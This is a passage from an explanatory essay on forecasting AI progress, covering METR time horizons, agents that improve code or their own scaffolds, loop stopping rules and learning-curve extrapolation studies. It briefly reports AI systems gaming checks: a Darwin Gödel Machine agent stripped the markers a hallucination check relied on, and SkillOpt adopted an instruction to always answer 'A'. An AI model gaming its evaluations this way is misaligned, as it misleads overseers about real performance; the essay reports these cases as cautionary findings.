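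The comparison has weaknesses. The 26.7 hours is a conversion from Epoch's index, since METR's own tasks were too short to measure a horizon that long. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible at every length, even a perfect model would only just reach the 80% reliability threshold, and any ordinary mistake would push its measured horizon towards zero.

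For forecasting, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A horizon that is 133 times shorter is about seven doublings behind. If both horizons double every 131 days, ordinary work lags the benchmark by about two and a half years, and the exponential forecast still holds for ordinary work, only that much later. METR's earlier research supports the idea of a constant lag, because it found similar exponential trends at different levels for other kinds of tasks. Naam reports that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, but four months of data from one company is weak evidence that it will.

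Reinforcement learning could produce such a growing gap, because it works best where a computer can check the answer. METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Newer models have improved even on this kind of task. According to Newsroom America, METR rated the best test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

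## Language-model agents that improve code, including their own

METR's time horizons keep rising because people and companies keep producing better models. Language-model agents now do part of that work, so their improvements could in principle feed on one another. People use "self-improvement" for three arrangements, which differ in what changes:

- An agent edits the code that trains another, usually much smaller, model.
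- An agent rewrites its own scaffold while the weights of its underlying model stay fixed.
- A system changes its own weights, for example by training on its own successful attempts.

An agent that writes better training code for a small model does not improve itself, so only scaffold rewriting and self-training are self-improvement loops. Even in these loops, the gains need not compound. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) distinguish systems that get better at a task through a fixed procedure from systems that also get better at improving themselves. They write that virtually all current language-model agents use a fixed procedure, and that no deployed system has convincingly gone beyond it.

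### Autoresearch: 700 experiments in two days

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch in March 2026. It gives a coding agent 630 lines of Python that train a small language model, along with written instructions and a time limit for each experiment. The agent edits the code, trains the model and checks the model's score in bits per byte, a measure of how well it predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). The agent keeps the change if the score improves; otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else.

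*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, or about 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and its training time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 (*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*). Moving to a larger model was a useful check, because an agent that tries 700 changes against the same test data will probably keep some that worked only by luck.

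If every two days brought the same cut, the training time would fall to about 21 minutes within a month. Karpathy did not forecast this, but he did predict that all the leading laboratories would use the method, with swarms of agents tuning small models and passing the best ideas up to larger ones. He granted that this would be much more complex at full scale, but called it "just engineering". Kahn explained that autoresearch had attracted attention because it resembled the old idea of an AI that improves itself faster and faster. However, the agent was working on a smaller and simpler model, not on itself.

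Other people soon tried the method. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used it to run 37 experiments overnight on a company model and reported a 19% gain. He also used a variant on Liquid, Shopify's twenty-year-old template software, and made it 53% faster on benchmarks after about 120 experiments (Willison, 2026). Willison thought this would have been impossible without the project's 974 automated tests, which check whether an edit has broken anything.

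The size of such gains depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code had. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that 1,197 experiments on three training tasks improved on the starting results by 0.81%, 4.59% and 38.7%.

### Gain against experiment number

Karpathy's headline result gives only a start and an end. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, used fuller records, the public logs of AutoSOTA, to see what happens in between. AutoSOTA takes the code behind published machine-learning papers and tries to improve its results. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

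| | Rounds 1–2 | Round 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that helped | 70% | 43% |
| Average gain from a helpful change | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Expected gain per attempt | 2.5% | 0.13% |

A late attempt was therefore worth about a twentieth of an early one.

Ji and Ding also ran Karpathy's loop for 100 experiments at a time, in four versions with five runs each:

| Version of the loop | Average improvement after 100 experiments |
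|---|---|
| Propose one change and test it | 7.1% |
| Propose several and test the first | 6.9% |
| Propose several and let a language model pick one to test | 8.4% |
| The same, with a memory of similar past attempts | 10.7% |

The version with a memory had gained 8.9% by experiment 30. At that rate it would have gained about 30% by experiment 100, almost three times its actual gain. Much of its early lead came from one change, a smaller batch size, which it found sooner. The simplest version had gained 3.3% by experiment 30 and largely levelled off after experiment 50.

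Progress slows during a run partly because useful changes become rarer, but Ji and Ding found that the model also gets worse at judging which changes will help. They showed a language model pairs of proposed changes, with the results hidden, and asked which would help more. Early in a run, its verdicts were right 82.8% of the time. Once the loop had accepted three or more changes, the model gave verdicts more often, but they were right only 56.9% of the time, not much better than chance. Showing it the outcomes of a few similar past attempts raised its late accuracy to 83.5%, while showing it the full history raised it only to 70.8%.

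The simple loop therefore plateaued partly because it made poor use of its own results. Adding a memory delayed the slowdown but did not eliminate it, since the best version gained only 1.8 percentage points in its last 70 experiments. Memory helped more on a forecasting task, where after experiment 50 the simple loop cut the error by another 4.1 points and the version with a memory cut it by another 17.7.

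### The comparison with older tuning methods

Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, methods that researchers have used for years to tune models automatically. Karpathy answered that the older search for network designs was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. But *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that an agent that only adjusts numerical settings offers little beyond what older tools do. Karpathy has acknowledged that his agent tends to do something like this without more specific instructions.

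*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Karpathy's task. Each method ran three times, with 24 hours of computing time and five minutes per experiment. The classical methods could adjust 14 settings, such as the learning rate and network depth. One of them, TPE, estimates which values good trials have in common. Another, CMA-ES, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards settings that work.

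| Method | Best score (bits per byte, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Starting settings | 0.991 |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing the code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Agent editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with suggestions from Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

Ferreira and colleagues found a gap of 0.0002 between agents using Opus 4.6 and TPE, about a tenth of the typical difference between two runs of the same method. That is better described as a tie, although they conclude that even the best agents fall short of the best older methods. The agents also had no internet access, which Karpathy had claimed as one of their advantages, and stronger models have come out since. Agents limited to the 14 settings did worse than random search, which suggests that a language model's advantage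 lies in changes no one has listed in advance.

Several of the language-model methods also kept proposing models too large for the computer's memory. One was given its full history of failures, yet 61% of its trials still crashed, compared with 56% for random search and 11% for TPE. Ferreira and colleagues ended their trial-by-trial charts at 300 trials because no method improved meaningfully after that.

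### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It takes half its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead, and keeps an archive of agents much as an evolutionary algorithm keeps a population:

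1. The archive starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
3. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests an improvement. The parent then edits its own code to make it.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works, even if it scores lower than its parent.

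Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%, while the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. Useful changes included more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts at a problem before choosing one. A single run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or roughly $700 per percentage point.

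The best score rose in steps. Some ancestors of the final agent had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest agent, the score reached only 23%. When they kept the archive but had the original agent make all the changes, it reached 39%. Most of the gain was therefore possible without agents getting better at modifying agents, though that improvement seems to have added about 11 points.

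If the score had kept rising at its average rate over the first 80 rounds, it would have reached 80% after another 80. In 2026, an agent with a simple scaffold and a newer Claude Sonnet model reached a comparable score more directly. It passed all the tests on 71% to 75% of a sample of similar tasks, though the sample was probably easier than average.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also cheated, as Eurisko's rule H59 had. In a separate experiment that rewarded agents for not making up tool results, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang stress that the system depends on outside benchmarks, so it can improve only as far as those benchmarks reliably distinguish better agents from worse ones.

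### CoEvoBench: the first candidate brings most of the gain

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *CoEvoBench* whether one improvement leads to the next. They gave each of five leading language models the task of improving a small agent built on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. These developer models could change the agent's scaffold, its weights or both. They had 24 hours, four graphics processors and $100 to spend on example solutions from a stronger model.

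The five kinds of task included repairing software, using apps and handling customer-service requests. The developers could study some tasks in full. For a second set, they saw only scores, which they used to compare candidate agents. Performance on a third set determined the final result. Each developer made three attempts at each kind of task, for a total of 75 attempts.

The starting agent averaged 1.1%. GPT-6 Astra raised this to 31.2%, Claude Opus 5 to 24.2%, and the other three developers to between 7.9% and 12.2%. A version with standard instruction training and a well-designed scaffold scored 37.4%.

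In runs that improved at all, the first candidate typically accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. It was the largest step in 25 of 28 runs that Xiao and colleagues reviewed. Later candidates set new records less and less often, but some of that decline would occur even if candidates came in random order. The second would then be the best so far half the time, and the tenth a tenth of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore shuffled the candidates within each run for comparison. After the first candidate, records were more common than in the shuffled runs only during the first half of the remaining attempts.

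The starting point exaggerates the early gains. The untrained model could not follow the required format on some tasks, so the first repair let it use abilities it already had. The first candidate also included all the work a developer did before its first scored test. The later slowdown did not come from a limit on the score, because even GPT-6 Astra's agents averaged 31.2% and the comparison system showed that 37.4% was possible.

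Changes to the scaffold and the weights also undid each other. In one of GPT-6 Astra's runs, training let the small agent solve five more tasks than the untrained model. After a change to the scaffold, the agent solved four fewer with the same trained weights. Retraining on examples from the new scaffold put it four ahead again. In the longest run, with 16 candidates, the only two late improvements came when GPT-6 Astra revised the scaffold and then retrained the model to suit it.

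Weaker developers also made less use of their results. When training failed, Qwen3.8-max generated more data and trained again, and it often evaluated candidates on the same tasks it had used for training. GPT-6 Astra stopped training for programming tasks when its tests showed no benefit, and submitted the original weights with a better scaffold.

None of these developers was improving itself, so CoEvoBench does not test whether a better agent also becomes a better developer. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, tried this on a small scale. A language model with fixed weights controlled a simulated robot arm and rewrote the rules and facts in its own instructions. With the revised instructions, it solved 18 to 42 more of 99 unfamiliar tasks than with the original ones. Each task had a limit of 14 requests to the model, and much of the gain came from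 needing fewer requests.

The system could also rewrite the method it used to revise those instructions. At first, it filled the method with advice about this particular robot, until Yang and Xu added a rule against that. One new method then passed its tests and led to higher scores, but three runs with each method were too few to show that it was better.

### Loops that flatten within a few rounds

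If most loops slow down early, a company can save money by stopping them when they do. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, October 2026) presents a rule for deciding when to stop. The rule was tested mainly on SkillOpt, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions while its weights stay fixed. In each round, SkillOpt tries the current and proposed instructions on the same validation tasks and keeps the better version.

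For each task, let X be 1 if only the new version gets it right, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they do equally well. The stopping rule starts with a value of 1 and, for every task, multiplies it by

1 + λ(ε − X)

Here ε is the smallest average gain worth having, which Yin and colleagues set at one percentage point, and λ determines how strongly each result counts. The value grows when gains are too small and shrinks when they are large. The loop stops when the value reaches 20.

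Suppose λ is 0.4 and there are 200 tasks. A round in which nothing changes multiplies the value by 1.004²⁰⁰, or about 2.2, so four such rounds in a row are enough to raise it from 1 to above 20, which stops the loop. A round that fixes four tasks and breaks none multiplies it by about 0.3. The rule also starts a new value in every round, so that large early gains do not hide a later stall. When any of these values reaches 20, the rule treats the round in which that value started as the end of worthwhile progress and returns the version from just before that round.

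| Test | Stopped at round | Tokens saved | Accuracy at the start | With early stopping | After the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 77.2% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 84.0% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| OfficeQA | 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 14.5% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

On SearchQA, the version from the first round did as well on new questions as the version from the full run. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had little room to rise further, but scores levelled off far below the maximum on SearchQA (about 82%) and OfficeQA (about 34%). With other models, the rule stopped the loop as late as round 12.

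SpreadsheetBench was an exception. Accuracy on its validation tasks rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11, and the rule never stopped the loop. Someone who had seen only the SearchQA and GSM8K results would have expected accuracy to level off by round 4.

A late rise in the score does not always reflect real improvement. On LiveMath, a mathematics test, SkillOpt improved early and then made little progress until round 16, when it adopted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning. Accuracy jumped because "A" was often the correct choice. The stopping rule would have ended the run at round 8, before the false gain, but it cannot detect such tricks.

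The rule also assumes that worthwhile gains do not return once they end, so it may stop a run before a late breakthrough. Its mathematical guarantee is modest, because while worthwhile gains continue, it ensures only that a false alarm takes at least 20 rounds on average, half the length of the longest runs. The comparisons with full runs are therefore more convincing than the guarantee.

Some agents decide when to stop. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports 54 runs in which six models, given no outside score, rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions they follow in every conversation. Both Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so within a few rounds. GPT-4o declared itself finished in only 11% of its runs, and in one run that Stroganov had extended, it kept elaborating its prompt for 101 rounds. The number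 of rounds an agent continues is therefore weak evidence of whether it is still improving.

### Why gains on a bounded score must run out

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, published a proof in September that such loops must eventually slow down. The argument is short. Let v₀ be an agent's starting score on a scale from 0 to 1, and let η₁, η₂ and so on be its expected gains in each round. After T rounds the score is v₀ plus all the gains so far, and it cannot exceed 1. Therefore

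η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ 1 − v₀

for any number of rounds. If the agent never gets worse, the gains must shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 20%, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, can gain a full percentage point in at most 80 rounds, or ten points in at most eight.

The theorem cannot be used to predict when the slowdown begins. An agent starting at 20% could gain one point in each of 80 rounds, and its curve would be a straight line with no sign of the limit until it reached 100%. The theorem applies to anything with a percentage score, including a system that keeps changing its weights or an entire company, so the limit is not specific to agents with fixed weights. It does not apply to scales without a maximum, such as METR's time horizon.

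Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also suppose that every model with fixed weights has a highest score it could reach with any scaffold it is able to build. If so, rewriting the scaffold can bring an agent closer to that score but never past it. They acknowledge that they have not proved this ceiling exists, and it could be far above current scores. A model with fixed weights that can write and run code might even train a better model and use it as a tool, in which case the original weights would not limit the agent much.

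If a better scaffold can extend what a fixed model can do, an agent may become much more capable without retraining. Developers' safety frameworks mostly call for new tests after training or a large increase in computing power, so such a gain could go untested. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore want auditors to track changes to the scaffold as well.

Running more agents does not necessarily raise the highest score they can reach. Choosing the best answer from several agents cannot beat the best score any of them could reach alone. A majority vote can, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. In a test with 30 agents built on Claude models, most failed on the same 23 of 55 tasks.

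The same experiment measured gains over four rounds of revision. After the first round, the average gain per round fell from 9.7 to 3.6 and then 3.3 percentage points for agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 15.6 to 6.8 and then 2.9 for those based on Claude Sonnet. However, the loop stopped whenever it solved a task, so each round had fewer and harder tasks left, which alone could produce much of the decline.

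Real programming work shows the same pattern but does not explain it. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at one company, the number of lines changed usually fell from one commit, or saved set of changes, to the next. It fell similarly in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, when people did all the work, so the decline is not evidence of a limit specific to fixed weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that could distinguish between the explanations. It would keep one model fixed, give it progressively better scaffolds, and test whether each scaffold lets the model solve tasks that it previously could not solve in any number of attempts.

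### What can raise the ceiling

A stronger base model is the most reliable way past a plateau in these studies. In CoEvoBench, Xiao and colleagues kept the developers' scaffolds but replaced the small model with its instruction-trained version. The average score rose from 21.8% to 33.9%, although the developers had never adapted their scaffolds to that version.

Ferreira and colleagues saw a similar jump when they combined CMA-ES with a language model. Two Qwen models and Gemini 3.1 Pro all ended between 0.9763 and 0.9767, which looked like a plateau until Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9739. But the smallest Qwen model reached 0.9744 when it made suggestions in 10% of trials instead of 30%. That result comes from only two runs, but it suggests that the apparent limit was partly due to how the researchers used the model.

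Better feedback can also help, as a memory of past attempts did in Ji and Ding's work. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite evidence that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often fail to improve and sometimes get worse. Running the code, measuring its speed or checking an answer gives the model new information for the next round.

Changing the weights has had mixed results. In CoEvoBench, training added 10.1 points on tasks that involved using tools and remembering information, but only 1.3 to 6.0 points on the other four kinds of task. CoEvoBench may underestimate what changing the weights can do, because all the developers trained on fixed sets of examples and none used reinforcement learning, which had worked well for DeepSeek in mathematics. Self-training also risks model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose variety and accuracy.

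AI companies themselves run the largest loop of this kind. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note, and some of that work presumably helps to build the next Claude. People still set many of the goals, and the company adds computing power with each generation, so no single agent alone produces the curve of progress across versions.

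A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible shows how long such progress can last when many people contribute. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, an average speed-up of less than 5% per record. Many early entries borrowed known techniques, while a third of the entries after January 2025 introduced new ones. AI agents shared credit with a human co-author for four of the records.

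## How often curve forecasts fail when they can be checked

AM, AlphaGo Zero and the other cases so far are a poor guide to how often extrapolation fails, because people remember them for being unusual. Machine-learning researchers have collected thousands of ordinary learning curves, so they can forecast the later part of each curve from the earlier part and measure the error. In these tests, guessing that performance will stay at its last observed value is often more accurate than fitting a formula.

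### Curves that break the usual assumptions

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of learning curves for 32 algorithms on 265 datasets, with a few per cent of the 8,480 combinations missing. The curves show error against training set size, not training time. Each algorithm is retrained from scratch at each size, so a curve does not follow one system as it improves. Sizes begin at 16 examples and grow by about 9% per step, with 25 repeats at each size.

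Most formulas for learning curves assume that more data never hurts (the curve is monotone) and that each further example helps less than the one before (the curve is convex). Yan and colleagues tested both assumptions:

1. For monotonicity, they found the two sizes between which the error rose most, that is, the largest C(n) − C(m) with n larger than m, where C is the average error.
2. For convexity, they took three sizes at a time, drew a straight line between the outer two points, and looked for the middle point that lay furthest above such a line.
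3. They used the 25 repeats to check whether chance could explain the violation. Searching through many pairs gives luck many opportunities, so they divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs or triples. A curve with 50 sizes has 1,225 pairs, so a rise counted only if chance would produce it less than once in 24,500 tries.

On a carefully chosen subset of 72 datasets, 9.9% of curves failed the first test, 11.5% failed the second and 14.9% failed at least one. On all 265 datasets, 15.4% failed at least one. A slightly less strict correction for luck raised the share to 19%.

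These results correct findings from an earlier version of the database. *LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the large majority of curves were largely well-behaved. It compared only neighbouring sizes, which can miss a slow rise, and it measured how large the violations were instead of counting the curves with a real one. When Yan and colleagues applied the new tests to the old curves, 8.1% failed. The new curves have four times as many sizes, which makes irregularities easier to detect. The earlier conclusion was too strong, but it had some basis, since most curves still pass.

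Failures are concentrated in a few algorithms. For decision trees, 1.5% of curves failed, compared with 38% for linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method, and 74% for TabNet, a neural network for tables of data. Rescaling the inputs reduced failures for a standard neural network from 29% to 7% but made little difference to most other algorithms.

The irregular curves would mislead a forecaster in different ways. About 5% had a peak, where the error falls, rises and then falls again. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, explain that the peak often comes when the number of examples roughly equals the number of input features. A linear method then has barely enough data to determine its settings, so small errors in the data can change them a lot. Someone who saw the curve only up to the rise might give up on the method just before its error fell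 again.

Another 6% of curves dipped, ending with a higher error than they had reached earlier. According to Loog and Viering, a dip can be permanent only if no model of the chosen type can represent the true pattern and training minimises something other than the error that the curve reports. TabNet's curves mostly failed for the opposite reason, starting slowly and then improving suddenly. Its default settings probably do not suit small datasets, but it did well on large ones, so an early forecast would have been too pessimistic.

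### Fitted formulas against the last observed value

People usually extrapolate a curve by choosing a formula, fitting its parameters to the observed points, and calculating its value further along. Mohr and colleagues compared fifteen formulas with a forecast that repeats the last observed value. They fitted each formula to the early part of a curve and used it to predict the error at the largest training set. The table gives the average rank of each of the sixteen forecasts, where 1 is best. MMF is an S-shaped curve with four parameters.

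| Share of the data observed | Last value | Power law, 2 parameters | Saturating exponential | Power law, 4 parameters | MMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 6.1 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 5.2 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

No formula was consistently best. The four-parameter power law had the best average rank up to 40%, although pairwise tests favoured MMF overall. At 80%, using the last value as the forecast beat every formula by a statistically significant margin. The two-parameter power law did badly because it predicts that the error will eventually reach zero. The saturating exponential can level off at any error, but it still ranked below the last value at every stage.

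How well a formula fits the observed points is a poor guide to how well it forecasts. On the points used for fitting, MMF had an average rank of 2.6, while repeating the last observed value had an average rank of 15.6, close to the worst possible. When Mohr and colleagues forecast the final error, MMF ranked 6.1 and the last value 6.3 over all their experiments. The sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons matched the observed points well but did not forecast well.

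Other studies also found the last value hard to beat. Kielhöfer, Mohr and van Rijn, in *Learning curve extrapolation techniques across extrapolation settings*, report that MMF generally does not outperform the last value. Wistuba and Pedapati (2020), in *Learning to Rank Learning Curves*, used partial training runs to rank image-recognition networks by their expected final accuracy. Ranking by the last value did better than some of the more elaborate methods.

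The last value is less useful for choosing between methods whose curves cross. Yan and colleagues tested successive halving, a procedure that trains several algorithms on a little data, drops the worst, and gives the rest more data. It almost always picked the best or second best of five algorithms whose curves seldom crossed, but did so less often for five whose curves crossed frequently.

### Forecasts that learn from other curves

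Fitting a formula to a learning curve relies only on the points observed so far, while newer methods also use information about what learning curves usually look like. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on ten million artificial curves. Each curve was a weighted sum of three growth formulas plus random noise, and ended higher than it began. Given the start of a new curve, the network outputs a probability for each range of values at every later step.

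An older method starts from the same assumptions but has to generate thousands of possible continuations for every forecast. Its best version took over 100 seconds per curve, while the network took less than a tenth of a second. On artificial curves, the probability density that the network assigned to the true later values roughly doubled as the share of the curve it was shown rose from 10% to 80%. On 20,000 real training curves, the network roughly matched or outperformed the older method.

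Adriaensen and colleagues then used the network to stop any training run whose estimated chance of beating the best result so far fell to 5%. This method matched or beat the results of full training two to six times faster on 45 of 53 datasets. It failed on all three tasks in one collection, where the curves have an inflection point, probably because none of the artificial curves had a similar shape. The network's forecasts therefore depend on the curve shapes its designers expected.

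Stopping rules can also fail because the forecast is too low. Wistuba and Pedapati found that an earlier method, by Domhan and colleagues, underestimated final performance when given only a short curve. Used from the start, it would have ended every run after a few epochs (passes through the training data), so they had to wait until epoch 30 of 100 before using it to stop runs.

Another approach learns from real curves. In *Learning Learning Curves* (2025), Turan, Tax and colleagues look up past curves that began like the new one and use them to continue it. On a varied collection, this worked better than fitting formulas. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, use a whole set of past curves to calculate two things: the average curve m(t), and the covariance k(t, t′), which measures how closely results at two times vary together. If a new run scores y at time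 t, the forecast for a later time t′ is

m(t′) + [k(t′, t) / k(t, t)] · (y − m(t))

Suppose past runs averaged 60% at epoch 10 and 80% at epoch 50, and each extra point at epoch 10 went with 0.4 extra points at epoch 50. A run that scores 70% at epoch 10 gets a forecast of 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 84%. Under this method, a run with an unusually good start is forecast to keep only part of its lead.

Lin and colleagues compared four forecasts on neural networks trained for 50 epochs on 35 datasets. The table shows the average error across the datasets for forecasts made from the first 40% of each curve, scaled so that the last value scores 100.

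| Forecast | Average error | Datasets on which it beat the last value |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 100 | |
| Power law | 156 | 2 of 35 |
| Prior-fitted network | 87 | 27 of 35 |
| Empirical Gaussian process | 77 | 32 of 35 |

The newer methods' advantage shrinks as more of the curve becomes visible. With 10% observed, the Gaussian process was the most accurate on every dataset. Predicting that the curve would stay at its last observed value was about as accurate as the prior-fitted network once half the curve was visible, and about as accurate as the Gaussian process at 90%.

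The power law did much worse here than in LCDB 1.0, perhaps because Mohr and colleagues fitted averages of 25 repeats, which are much smoother than the curve from a single training run. The Gaussian process also had the large advantage of access to about 1,000 earlier curves from the same dataset, and its accuracy improved steadily as Lin and colleagues gave it more.

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach. In *Architecture-Aware Learning Curve Extrapolation via Graph Ordinary Differential Equation* (2024), the prior-fitted network made forecasts from 10 epochs of training on a small dataset about cars. Its average error was 7% for a forecast of 80 epochs, 9% for 140 and 10% for 200. On a second small dataset, the error rose from 8% to 9%. These errors are modest, but the networks, the data and the training method all stayed the same.

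### Smooth trends that do not predict particular tasks

Developers of language models train small models, measure how well they predict unseen text, and extrapolate to estimate how much better a larger model would do. These trends are often smooth, but it is much less certain whether they also predict performance at a particular task, such as answering questions about a passage.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They looked for tasks that followed the formula

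y = a · e^(cx) + b

where y is the score on the task and x measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of these trends and did not count failed forecasts, so it would be wrong to conclude that 61% of forecasts fail.

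The shape also depends on how researchers set up the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and another one, and highlighted three whose trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study because the models were too similar in how well they predicted text, but the wider range in Gadre's study revealed one. Even the choice of text for measuring x could reverse which training data appeared better.

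*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* gives one reason why task scores are harder to predict. A multiple-choice score depends on how the probability of the right answer compares with those of a few wrong ones. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 15% to 35%. The model now gets the question wrong, so forecasting the score requires predicting both changes.

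A trend can also have a structural break, after which it follows a different curve, an idea for which Lourie and colleagues cite Caballero and colleagues. In an invented example, error falls as 100·n^(−0.1) until n reaches 1,000, then in proportion to n^(−0.4). A forecaster with perfect data up to 1,000 would predict an error of 32 at n = 100,000, but the true error would be 8. If the exponents were swapped, the forecast would be far too optimistic. Points from before the break do not show that it is coming, so fitting them better does not help.

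Some breaks in the curve come from how the test is scored. If a test gives no credit for partly correct answers, scores can stay near zero while a model improves, then rise quickly. Changing the scoring method sometimes reveals steady progress, but Lourie and colleagues note that other sudden improvements remain.

### Bacteria that kept improving past a fitted ceiling

The last value also does well because people tend to choose the length of a training run so that little improvement remains at the end. Evolution has no such chosen endpoint. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria from the same ancestor, and they have been evolving in the laboratory ever since. Researchers can revive frozen samples of the ancestor and grow them alongside its descendants to measure relative fitness, which is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's.

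After 10,000 generations, the experiment seemed to have reached a plateau. In *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification* (1994), Lenski and Travisano described rapid gains over roughly the first 2,000 generations and almost no change over the last 5,000. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski returned to the question with data from 50,000 generations in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013). They compared two formulas for fitness w at generation t:

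- a hyperbola, w = 1 + at/(t + b), which levels off at 1 + a;
- a power law, w = (bt + 1)^a, which slows down but has no ceiling.

When Wiser and colleagues fitted a hyperbola and a power law to only the first 20,000 generations of bacteria, the hyperbola underestimated later fitness, while the power law predicted it closely. Both formulas have two parameters, so extra flexibility does not explain the power law's better predictions. They also derived the power law from a model of evolution in which beneficial mutations compete with one another and help less as the bacteria become fitter. Progress can therefore keep slowing without approaching a fixed limit.

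The mistake is easy to make. With round values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.004, the power law gives a fitness of 1.36 at generation 5,000, 1.55 at 20,000 and 1.70 at 50,000. A hyperbola through the first two points has a ceiling of 1.68 and predicts 1.62 at generation 50,000. The power law passes that ceiling before generation 44,000 but doesn't reach a fitness of 2 until about generation 256,000. Someone who predicted a plateau would therefore be wrong about the limit, but their fitness predictions would stay fairly close for a long time.

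### How far these results apply to demonstrations

The shares of irregular curves in LCDB 1.1 (15%) and of predictable language tasks (39%) don't measure how likely an impressive demonstration is to mislead. A curve can fail Yan and colleagues' tests because of a small bump that hardly affects a forecast, or pass them and then level off much earlier than a forecaster expected.

The collections also include dull runs and failures, which published demonstrations mostly leave out. The Gaussian process corrects for an unusually good start by comparing it with an average, but nobody knows the average for self-improving agents or evolved robots. Forecasts from demonstrations are therefore probably too optimistic more often than forecasts from complete collections.

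Extrapolations from AI demonstrations also reach much further. A forecast from the first 10% of a 50-epoch run extends the curve tenfold, to an endpoint and on a scale that the forecaster already knows. People who extrapolate from a game to general intelligence change the task as well as the amount of training, and even the best method in these comparisons had no way to extrapolate from one task to another.

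The last observed value is still a useful baseline for checking whether a more elaborate forecast is any more accurate. For Ji and Ding's best code-improving loop, a straight line through the first 30 experiments missed the final gain by 19 percentage points, while the last value missed it by 1.8 points.

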